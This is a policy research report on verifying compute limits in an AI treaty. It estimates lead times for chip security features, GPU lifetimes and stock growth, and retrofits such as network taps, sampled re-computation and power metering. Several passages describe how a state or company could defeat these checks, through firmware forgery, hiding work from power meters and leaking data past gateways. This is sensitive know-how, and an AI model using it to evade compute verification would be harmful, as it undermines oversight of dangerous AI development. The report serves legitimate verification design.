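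This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates share authors and sources. Ansari takes both figures from the CNAS authors and rounds the lower total up from 5.5 years. Aarne worked on two of the estimates. Scher and Thiergart cite the CNAS work for many of their entries and thank Petrie for discussion or feedback. Together, the estimates amount to a few informed guesses and one set of data on how quickly new Nvidia chips displace old ones. A schedule from a chip maker would be more useful than another survey.

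Scher and Thiergart, who wrote their paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, also give times for separate mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Time to design and implement | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity that resists forgery | 1–3 years | High |
| Usage licenses through firmware on current chips | 1–3 years | Medium |
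| Chips that show tampering | 1–5 years | High |
| Location checks based on signal delay | 2–4 years | High |
| FlexHEG | 2–5 years | Medium |
| Built-in limits on fast links between chips | 3–5 years | Medium |
| Blocking the operations used in training | 2–15 years | Low |

They assume political will like that of the United States after the September 11 attacks, call their assumptions very optimistic, and have low confidence in most of the numbers. Optimistic assumptions are useful to a planner, who needs to know the fastest feasible time. But their two-year minimum for new chips includes the time for those chips to fill the stock, which takes at least 2.7 years on Petrie and Aarne's figures. Both estimates can be right only if governments force owners to switch off or replace older chips early.

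O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, concluded that lead times are too long for research to be purely reactive. They don't estimate how long those lead times are. Petrie is again a co-author.

### Why the treaty features are furthest behind

Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms into four grades: deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. Six of them form the core of a treaty system. Four of the six still need research: tamper-resistant operation counters, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. The other two are physical inspection, which is ready, and control of the chip supply chain, which is partly ready. Domestic regulation can rely much more on tools that already exist, such as cloud companies' billing records.

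The grades are one person's judgments from published work, and part of the pattern follows from how Ansari defines the task. A treaty feature has to withstand a state that owns the chips, while a domestic one usually has to withstand a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect. The same technology can therefore get two grades. Remote attestation, for example, is graded as near-term on commercial security hardware but as needing research if it has to resist a state.

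*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), also from MIRI, likewise rates hardware-enabled mechanisms as low in readiness, which it defines as lacking even functional prototypes. That is a little harsh, since by August 2024 engineers were already building a FlexHEG demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, according to Petrie and colleagues, and a prototype that measures power use existed by April 2025. But the demonstration was never meant to meet all the security requirements, and meeting them would take years.

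### What could shorten or lengthen the work

Using what is already on the chip would save the most time. The H100 has secure boot, signing keys fused in at the factory, and some protection against reinstalling old firmware. Nvidia's chips also reportedly contain 10 to 40 small management processors, and Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update could turn some of them into guarantee processors. Such an update would avoid having to manufacture new chips and wait for old ones to go out of use. They estimate that a FlexHEG could be in use within two to four years if it needed only new firmware or added parts.

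Only the manufacturer can sign new firmware, so Nvidia would have to cooperate. An attacker can also make some chips accept forged firmware by disturbing their voltage as they check the signature. Scher and Thiergart consider firmware licenses very unlikely to withstand attacks by a state unless inspectors add cameras or similar safeguards.

AI could speed up circuit design and the writing of checking software. If it halved the development time Petrie and Aarne estimate, their total would fall from 3.7–7.9 years to 3.2–5.9. The gain is modest at the low end because better design tools would not speed up the retirement of old chips. Attackers could use the same AI to search for flaws.

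Emergency money would help most with research. A government could pay for three enclosure designs at once, so that if one failed, it wouldn't lose two years. CNAS also suggests promising chip makers access to foreign markets if they add the features, an incentive that needs no public money. Export enforcement could also create demand for the technology before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export checks as a trial for treaty verification, including location checks that time a chip's replies to trusted servers. But location checks don't show what a chip is computing, so the trial would cover only part of the problem.

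Making the features secure against states is the most likely cause of delay. As of April 2025, only four devices on sale had the top rating for tamper resistance under the US standard FIPS 140. They came from two makers, and attackers had publicly broken an older product from one of them. AI chips are also hard to seal in because they give off so much heat. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart paper still warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's private key and fake its location.

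Ansari would accept a lower standard, in which tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find. A state laboratory can alter a single chip, but altering thousands one by one would cost too much. This standard seems right for a rule about large training runs, which need thousands of chips. It doesn't address a back door added at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

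Manufacturers may also resist. They would have to open parts of a proprietary design to outsiders, and a faulty authorization block could shut down a customer's chip. Petrie and Aarne count from when the manufacturer begins active work, and the CNAS estimate assumes that leading firms are already involved. If Nvidia refused for two years, a planner would have to add those years to both estimates.

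### A second deadline

Governments can get a feature into nearly every new AI chip only while a few firms make nearly all of them. For now, those firms have little competition. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

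Ansari expects this hold to weaken as China builds up its own industry. Developers also need less compute for the same result, and they are learning to train models over ordinary internet connections. The opportunity closes in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and about 2036 on optimistic ones. The work would take 5.5 to 8 years, so a program that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That would probably be too late on the pessimistic assumptions but in time on the optimistic ones.

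Neither date deserves much confidence. One researcher whom Ansari cites says China's chip manufacturing is generations behind in key areas, while another says Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Ansari also describes a game-theoretic model in which Yoon and colleagues find that overly strict export controls can speed up the development of a rival's own chip industry. A government that forced the features on foreign buyers could therefore bring the deadline forward.

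The deadline is also less strict if China joins the agreement. Its factories could then build in the features too, and the remaining worry would be a secret factory making chips without them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that no secret factory could make frontier AI chips today and that this will probably remain true for some years. They expect that as the compute needed for a violation falls, hidden data centers will become a problem before hidden factories do, because a chip factory is larger and harder to conceal.

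## How long installed chips stay in service

AI chips sold before a verification feature reaches the market will not have it, and many will keep running for years. How many years depends partly on how a chip's lifetime is defined. Its physical life ends when it fails, its economic life ends when the owner would do better to replace it, and its accounting life is the period over which the owner spreads the purchase price in its accounts. Physical life matters most for verification, because a chip that one owner has written off can still train a model for another.

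### Until they fail

Many people claim that the GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes) in AI data centers last three years at most under heavy use. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the claim to a Tom's Hardware article, which took it from an anonymous investor's tweet quoting an unnamed architect at Google. The quotation probably came from a service that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions, which rewards them for sounding sure. The architect gave no failure data and was only guessing about chips in near-constant use.

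The best long record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran on 18,688 Nvidia GPUs from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with a memory error, 1,127 lost their connection to the rest of the computer, and 15,099, or 78 percent, had no recorded failure.

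That doesn't mean 78 percent served for seven years. Titan used more than 30,000 GPUs in its 18,688 slots, so technicians must have removed over 11,000, far more than the recorded failures. Titan went through three rounds of repairs to its GPUs and their mountings, which probably explains many of the removals. Both kinds of failure were typical signs of faulty resistors on the circuit boards, a defect that other models may not share.

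In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GPU-years of service on Titan and found that survival depended on cooling. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet. According to Goedecke, over 95 percent of GPUs in the bottom third survived three years. At six years, survival in that third was still above 90 percent for the GPUs nearest the cold air and above 60 percent for those farthest from it.

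Modern chips run much hotter, so they may not last as long, and the evidence on them covers shorter periods. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days. Epoch AI calculates that this is one failure per nine years of GPU operation, compared with one per 2.9 years for Titan. The Titan figure is hard to reconcile with the later data, which show 4,220 failures over more than 100,000 GPU-years, or less than one failure per 20 GPU-years. The 2.9-year figure probably counts many faults that did not permanently disable the chip. Epoch treats both of its figures as lower bounds on how long chips last. For its model, it chose an average life of five years, roughly midway between them.

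Many chip faults only interrupt service. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) followed a University of Illinois cluster for 855 days. Its 1,168 GPUs included A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, and H100s. The GPU servers were available 99.5 percent of the time. Resetting a GPU or restarting its server cleared many serious errors, and engineers replaced GPUs that kept producing memory faults. Cui and colleagues project that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent more GPUs than the work requires, to cover for those out of service. The need for spares wouldn't stop a state from running old chips in secret.

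Cloud companies also say they still use very old chips. Google claims to have eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, running at full utilization. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Executives have reasons to say such things, and Goedecke notes that Amazon might have been replacing broken A100s from a stockpile. But these claims are better evidence than the tweet. A planner should expect most well-cooled chips to work for at least five or six years.

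### Until replacement pays

The case for a short economic life is stronger. In *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, Tully (2026) reports that Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates calculated that an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a 137 percent return, but was losing over $4,400 by its fourth year. Brightman concludes that AI hardware loses its value in about three years, even though it can run much longer.

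But Brightman's definition of obsolescence counts part of the purchase price and the cost of capital as a cost each year, which makes sense when deciding whether to buy a chip. An owner deciding whether to switch one off has already paid for it, and will keep it running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. For example, if $5,000 of the fourth year's costs were depreciation, the H100 that lost $4,400 would still have brought in $600 in cash.

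Owners who are short of electricity have a better reason to replace chips early. According to figures Goedecke cites, Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times the work. A data center with a fixed power supply could then get 2.5 times as much computing from the newer chips, so it might remove A100s that were still profitable. Oak Ridge replaced its Titan supercomputer with a newer one, although Titan could have kept running.

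Chips removed from a data center may stay in service under a new owner. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports that the research firm Alpine Macro expects demand for old chips to stay strong. Answering users' questions often doesn't require the latest hardware, and better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it originally was. Chinese buyers also want more chips than they can get legally. A resold chip is worse for a verifier than one that stays where it is, because the new owner may be harder to find.

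Shortages also keep old chips in service. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent between January and May 2026. At higher rental prices, an H100 that looked almost worthless in 2025 calculations may stay profitable for several more years.

### Until the books say zero

The large cloud companies depreciate their AI hardware over about five or six years. The period they choose has a big effect on reported profits. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year to costs if the company spreads the price over six years, but $10,000 if it uses three. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the companies of stretching the period to inflate their profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Alpine Macro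 replied that such fears were overstated. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in 2026 that the company's chips and servers had a useful life of five to six years.

A verifier can learn little from the dispute about when chips will go out of use. A company can run a chip for years after its book value reaches zero, or scrap it long before. Even if Burry is right about the profits, most of the H100s sold in 2023 could still be working in 2029. Depreciation schedules would matter if a government ordered companies to give up their old chips, because the companies would probably ask for the book value as compensation. After three years, that $30,000 chip has a book value of $15,000 on a six-year schedule and zero on a three-year one.

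### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Chips that last six years or more would be a serious obstacle if the installed stock were stable. But the stock has been growing so fast that old chips soon become a small part of it. Suppose that from a certain date every new chip carries a verification feature, that the stock grows g-fold a year, and that nobody retires anything. A stock of S becomes S × g^t after t years, and S of that is old. The share with the feature is therefore

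1 − g^(−t)

Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its speed relative to an H100.

Epoch AI's more recent estimate is lower, with the capacity sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Both estimates measure growth in sales, but the stock grows at the same rate only after sales have grown steadily for some time. The stock tripled in 2025 because the surge of 2023 was still having an effect. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, so 2.5 is now a better value for g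 than 3.3.

| Time since the rule took effect | Share with the feature, g = 3.3 | g = 2.5 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% | 60% | 33% |
| 2 years | 91% | 84% | 56% |
| 3 years | 97% | 94% | 70% |
| Time to reach 90% | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 5.7 years |

These results fit Petrie and Aarne's figure of 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace an old generation in frontier development. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, newer chips would make up 92 to 97 percent of it by then.

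The formula assumes that every chip sold after the starting date has the feature, which would take a strict rule. The rule would have to cover old designs, because chip makers keep selling them after launching new ones. Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell chips in late 2024, but Epoch estimates that it sold about 680,000 more H100s and H200s, from the previous generation, in the first nine months of 2025. The rule would also have to cover every large manufacturer. Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60 percent of total capacity. If only 60 percent of new capacity had the feature, and capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the share of installed capacity with the feature after three years would be 56 percent instead of 94. Exempting Google's chips alone would leave a large gap, since their supplier, Broadcom, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026.

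### Why the share is misleading

If the world's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, 97 percent of it will have the feature after three years. The remaining 3 percent will be every chip that existed when the rule took effect, and a cheater doesn't need a large share of the total.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 of them for 90 days, at 40 percent of peak speed:

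10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000

All 15 million chips could therefore carry more than 460 such runs at once. The chips belong to many owners in many places, so nobody could organize 460 secret runs. But a verifier who accounted for 99 percent of the chips would still have lost track of 150,000, enough for four such runs. The largest run in Epoch AI's list of key findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and a run of that size would need about 1 percent of the stock for 90 days.

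Old chips are slightly easier to detect because they use more power for the same work. An A100 is less than a third as fast as an H100, so the same run would take about 100,000 of them. A data center typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, so the total would be around 80 megawatts, compared with about 35 megawatts on Nvidia's much newer B300s. But as developers need fewer operations for the same result, a given set of old chips can produce better models every year.

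Failures reduce the old stock slowly. Because the stock has grown rapidly, the average H100-equivalent in service is about a year old. If chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 18 months, as Epoch's model assumes, about 73 percent of the old capacity would still work three years after the rule took effect, about 29 percent after five years and 4 percent after seven. The Titan data suggest that real chips may last longer.

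### What a year's delay costs

When the stock of chips grows quickly, older chips soon make up a small share of it, but delaying the feature also leaves many more chips without it, because every chip sold in the meantime lacks it. At 3.3-fold growth a year, 15 million H100-equivalents without the feature become about 50 million after a one-year delay and 163 million after two years.

An increase close to the first of these has already happened. Epoch now estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running in data centers. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, enough for more than 1,500 runs of 10^26 operations. If modified chips first shipped at the end of 2027, about the earliest feasible date, about 125 million H100-equivalents without the feature would already have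 been sold.

This calculation is not reliable far into the future. Four years at the same rate would give about 2 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. At the B300's efficiency, that much computing capacity would need over 2,000 gigawatts, about 400 times New York City's average consumption. Chips will become more efficient, but growth will almost certainly slow before then.

While the installed stock is growing fast, a new chip feature can reach nine-tenths of it within about two and a half years of launch, whenever that is, so there is no single date after which adding one becomes pointless. But each year's delay multiplies the number of old chips that someone has to find, monitor or remove. A late start can be made up fairly quickly if the aim is to see most of the world's computing, but it matters much more if the aim is to rule out a single secret training run, which new chips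 can't do without a separate plan for the old ones.

### What would change the calculation

Slower growth would weaken the case for relying on new chips. Epoch expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, and sees no guarantee that rapid growth will continue. If sales stayed at about 30 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly what the estimates above imply for 2026, chips with the feature would make up only 64 percent of the stock after three years. Delay would do less harm, since each year of it would add 30 million chips without the feature rather than 75 million, but the existing stock would remain important for much longer.

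A government could also order owners to retire their old chips, which would make up a smaller share of capacity as the total grew. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, old chips would provide 40 percent of it one year after the rule took effect, 16 percent after two years and 6 percent after three. It would be extremely hard to persuade the public or the companies to accept shutting down 40 percent of the world's AI computing. Shutting down 6 percent might be acceptable, but only if other countries did the same. Inspectors would have to see the chips destroyed, and they would need good ownership records to know whether any were missing.

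Buying the chips back would meet less resistance but would be expensive. By Epoch's figures, a new B300 costs $43,000, or about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, so 50 million H100-equivalents would cost $850 billion. If prices fell by 30 percent a year, as Epoch assumes in its model of Nvidia's stock, the cost after three years would be about $290 billion, although the 2026 shortage shows that old chips don't always get cheaper. If sales were voluntary, the owners least willing to sell would include anyone planning to cheat. The payments would work better as compensation for compulsory retirement.

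Concentrated ownership helps with all of these measures. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Many of the companies that train the largest models rent most of their chips from these five, so a government could reach much of the old stock by dealing with a few American firms. A rival state would want the same access to Chinese owners' chips, some of which the owners may not admit to having. Epoch finds that trade data are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. If the five companies' share is still 71 percent, the other 29 percent of a stock of 50 million chips could carry out about 450 runs of 10^26 operations each.

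## What can be added to chips already installed

It may still be possible to check the tens of millions of chips sold without verification features, contrary to a common view. Nobody can change the circuits of a chip in service, but its owner can switch on security functions it already has, and a verifier can put instruments around it. This gives opponents of early building a good objection to the lead-time argument, though its strength depends on how well the retrofits work. If technicians could fit monitors within months of an agreement, there would be little reason to start a hardware program that takes four to eight years.

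### Switching on what the chip already has

Confidential computing is a mode in which a chip encrypts the data it is working on, so that even the server's owner can't read it. Chip makers developed it for commercial customers with sensitive data, but its attestation is useful to a verifier too. On Nvidia's chips, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), attestation works roughly like this:

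1. Nvidia fuses a secret identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
3. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's own.
4. The GPU sends a signed report identifying its firmware and driver, and the verifier checks the signature and the contents.

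The server's main processor signs a similar statement about the software it loaded at launch, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. Together the two statements prove that a genuine Nvidia chip started with particular software. They reveal little about the job if that software runs any program the owner gives it, so a verifier would have to require software that runs or logs only declared work.

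The site needs only a compatible main processor and a restart in the right mode, not a new device. The H100, from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, doesn't encrypt its own memory or its fast links to other GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The newer Blackwell chips encrypt both. On the B300, a Blackwell model, an operator can create protected groups of up to eight GPUs, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), but a large training run uses thousands. Ansari considers the technology better suited to limited checks on single GPUs than to whole frontier training runs.

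This evidence is already useful for checking a company. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization. Harack thinks others could use the method at scale today. That is plausible for auditing test results or data samples, but not for logging a frontier training run.

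Harack also warns that nobody designed confidential computing to withstand the great powers. The certificates all lead back to Nvidia, so a Chinese verifier checking an American data center would have to trust an American company not to help its own government forge them.

### Recording what goes in and out

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep exact records of trading traffic, and the German exchange has disclosed that it runs dozens. The easiest place to put one is where a data center connects to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway for this purpose. It would intercept all traffic and rewrite any features of a packet that could hide a message, such as its timing and header numbers. It would then compute a hash of the contents,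 a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier would receive only the hash, and the data center's owner would keep the data. Later the verifier could pick some hashes and require the owner to submit the matching data for analysis in a secure facility.

The gateway makes a fixed record of what entered and left. It can't prevent a secret computation, but it makes the results hard to get out. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* roughly estimates that about 100 bits a second could still leave undetected, but nobody has checked this figure against a real data center's traffic. At that rate, getting a one-terabyte model out would take about 2,500 years, but a page of text would take four minutes. A gateway is therefore much better at keeping a secret model inside the building than at stopping its owner from asking it questions there.

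The gateway hardware is cheap. Cankaya calculates that a data center with 200,000 GPUs sends out about 600 gigabits a second when answering users' questions. Even with 100 times as much traffic, the parts would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that xAI's Colossus 1 data center cost. Physical security is more demanding, since a gateway is useless if someone can carry a drive out of the building or run a second cable.

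Taps between the chips would reveal more, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results. Cankaya estimates that taps recording only random samples would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent as much as the data center. Taps work best on optical fiber, where a simple splitter can divert some of the light. Inside racks, chips often communicate over copper, and tapping copper requires new electronics and help from the manufacturer. Cankaya expects this work to take at least a year before production could begin. Some groups of Google's TPUs contain more than 9,000 chips, so a whole frontier training run could take place inside one group without its traffic crossing a tap at the group's edge.

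Taps can also conflict with confidential computing. An owner who holds the encryption keys can hand them over once they are no longer in use, but in confidential mode the keys may stay inside the chip, where the owner can't reach them. A verifier who asked for both retrofits without planning how they would work together could end up with fingerprints of data that nobody can decode.

A gateway with cameras and occasional inspections would probably provide strong evidence of a company's compliance, because evading it takes accomplices and physical access. A state has both, and it can also try less obvious routes around the gateway, such as radio signals or the power lines, and rehearse them in secret on a copy of the system.

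### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier can check a declaration by repeating some of the work. The prover declares the code, data and model behind each segment of computing. The verifier then picks segments at random, re-runs them on a small set of chips that both sides can guard (a "trusted cluster"), and compares the results. This can show that the declared work produced the declared results. The method needs little equipment at the data center, but the prover has to store detailed records.

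Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs n of them. The chance that all n are honest is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1 percent and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

| Segments re-run | Chance of catching a cheater if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
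| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of segments doesn't appear in the formula, so a small cluster can check a very large data center. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verification between rival states, relies heavily on this property. But a cheater may need far less than 1 percent of the work. A training run of 10^26 operations would take only about 0.064 percent of the capacity of 50 million H100-equivalents. The verifier would have to re-run about 4,700 equal-sized segments to have a 95 percent chance of exposing such a run disguised as other work.

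The formula assumes that the verifier draws segments at random, and only after the prover has committed to its records. Hashes from a tap can provide that commitment. The formula also assumes that the prover has declared all its work, since the verifier can't draw undeclared segments. The verifier therefore has to combine sampling with taps or meters that show whether the declarations are complete.

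The formula also assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If that happened only half the time, 300 re-runs would have a 78 percent chance of exposing one, instead of 95 percent. Honest segments must also always pass. If one in a thousand failed by accident, 26 percent of honest provers would fail an audit of 300 segments.

A check can fail by accident because GPUs don't always give exactly the same answer twice. For example, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. *DiFR* (2025) presents a way to compare a model's outputs despite this. The method reliably detects a wrongly configured model from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (word fragments). A second version compares the model's internal calculations and can detect some deviations from a single token. But both versions check models that are answering questions, not models in training.

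A company would find it hard to fake results that match when a verifier repeats the computation, but Baker and colleagues warn that the party being checked might construct data that passes this test without having done the work. A state could also tamper with the chips the verifier uses to repeat the computation. The draft design would therefore withhold the claimed result from those chips, so that a compromised chip could not copy it.

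Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for a trusted cluster. They let the prover's own chips show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. According to the draft's calculations, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a fairly small model with current software. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95 percent sure that less than 0.028 percent of the answers broke the rules.

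### Measuring the power

A verifier could use a power meter to estimate how much computing took place, or to find out what kind it was, without relying on anything the prover's chips report.

A power meter alone gives a poor estimate of how much computation a chip has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how much energy operations use on Nvidia's A100. Even when the verifier has confirmed that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers, each operation can use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the data. A cheater can run the declared work on data that needs little energy and claim that it needed a lot. That frees up to 1.09 picojoules per operation, while a hidden operation on 8-bit numbers can use as little as 0.51. Each declared operation can therefore hide about two others, if the chip has time to run them.

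In the worst case, the declared work keeps the chip busy for 42 percent of the time. Hidden 8-bit work fills the other 58 percent at twice the speed, and 0.58 × 2 is 1.16, so the meter could miss hidden work equal to 116 percent of everything the chip could have done openly. This is a theoretical limit, but in a test the researchers hid 41 percent without raising the total energy above what honest work could explain.

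More information narrows the gap:

| What the verifier has besides the meter | Hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Confirmation of the number format | 116% |
| Also re-runs the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed | 34% |
| Also can assume that hidden work uses as much energy as a real AI model | 7.1% |
| Also can assume that the chip was never idle and cold | 5.9% |

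No method of learning the clock speed is ready for use, and without knowing that speed, re-running the work leaves the limit at about 100 percent. Kimpson and colleagues also took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, which a real verifier couldn't trust.

Identifying the kind of work a chip is doing has gone better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables and recorded the current 10 million times a second. On models new to it, their software told training apart from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

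A test from November 2026 used a different method that needs no examples of cheating. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded an H200's supply current while it did only its declared work, then flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

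That false-alarm rate could be much higher under real work, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising them together, which a large training run should cause, but Kimpson tested only one GPU and one small model.

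The prover could also tamper with the recording of declared work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one type of disguised training and gave no warning that it was failing. Someone the verifier trusts would therefore have to watch the prover's chips make the recording.

Metering whole data centers would take far fewer devices. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter designed to detect this rhythm. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs and, over a day, at least 87 percent of runs using the best disguise they found. In small experiments, that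 disguise raised the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. No one has yet repeated this with measurements from a real data center.

Meters already look useful for flagging a possible violation by a company, though not for proving one. They may be the best retrofit for checking a state, because they don't rely on the prover's hardware, but nobody has yet tested them against an opponent who studies the detector and adapts.

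### The pilots of 2026

Two companies are now assembling these parts into systems. Amodo, the hardware firm, is combining network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. It also hosts the H200 that Kimpson used. Lucid Computing, a startup, has instrumented racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster so that others can attack them. A government-funded red team, hired to break the system, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a good arrangement because a company selling verification has little reason to publicize its own failures. Amodo's account of the two projects describes how they work but includes no results.

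The field is still small. On May 17, 2026, the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on verifying AI development for more than 100 researchers and engineers. According to the organizers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), much of the discussion was about proving which version of a model is running. This seems feasible with current methods, and companies would pay for it. Proving how a model was trained was left for future research. Many of the methods were not ready for use at scale, and the summary describes current confidential computing as generally impractical for training or running the most powerful models.

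Nobody has publicly shown taps, re-running and sensors working together on a real training run across thousands of chips, or withstanding a state's best attackers. A verifier also can't retrofit a data center it doesn't know about, and the draft design doesn't address that problem.

### How far retrofits move the deadline

The retrofit objection is right about the hardware. If gateways and re-running work as their designers expect, a government could sign a limit on large training runs before most of the world's chips have new features. The value of those features, V in the test for starting early, would then be only what they add to the retrofits.

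Retrofits would still add precision. Baker and colleagues think that devices outside the chip suit the early years of an agreement, before compute requirements fall so far that hiding even a small fraction of compute is dangerous. Retrofits could cover the period while chips with built-in features, such as FlexHEGs, replace the old ones.

But retrofits have lead times too. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Harack thinks a complete and robust system will take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Deployment within weeks or months is a requirement of the draft design, not an estimate of how long the work will take.

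Manufacturing would probably not be the slowest part of deploying gateways. At Cankaya's cautious price estimate, enough gateways for 50 million H100-equivalents would cost only about $220 million. Putting a current probe on every chip is a much bigger job because it requires making and fitting tens of millions of devices. The trusted clusters can be small, but both sides have to agree on where the clusters are located and who guards them.

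Access to the sites is harder to speed up. A government can arrange trials in a domestic data center now, and perhaps pass a law that lets technicians into the rest. It can't install anything in a rival's data centers until the rival agrees, so all of that installation has to happen within the warning time. If the warning is a year and installation takes nine months, the two sides have three months for everything else. They could meet that schedule only if engineers had already built the devices, attackers had tried to break them, and both sides had accepted the designs.

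## How to fund verification research ahead of a treaty: Project Vela and the nuclear test ban

Someone has to fund those devices, and the test attacks on them, before any treaty calls for either. The United States funded verification research early and on a large scale with Project Vela, which it began in 1959 while negotiating a nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union. The project studied how to detect secret tests. The research largely succeeded, but a treaty banning all tests wasn't ready to sign until 1996 and has never come into force.

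### One explosion to study

In the 1950s, radioactive fallout turned many people against nuclear testing. The Soviet Union wanted to stop the tests first and arrange controls later, while the United States wanted controls first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to monitor a ban before diplomats negotiated one. He wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, that "with the practicalities already worked out," an agreement could take effect very soon after ratification. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) quotes the letter, which contains an early form of the lead-time argument. Khrushchev had objected that technical experts couldn't solve a political problem, but he agreed to the talks.

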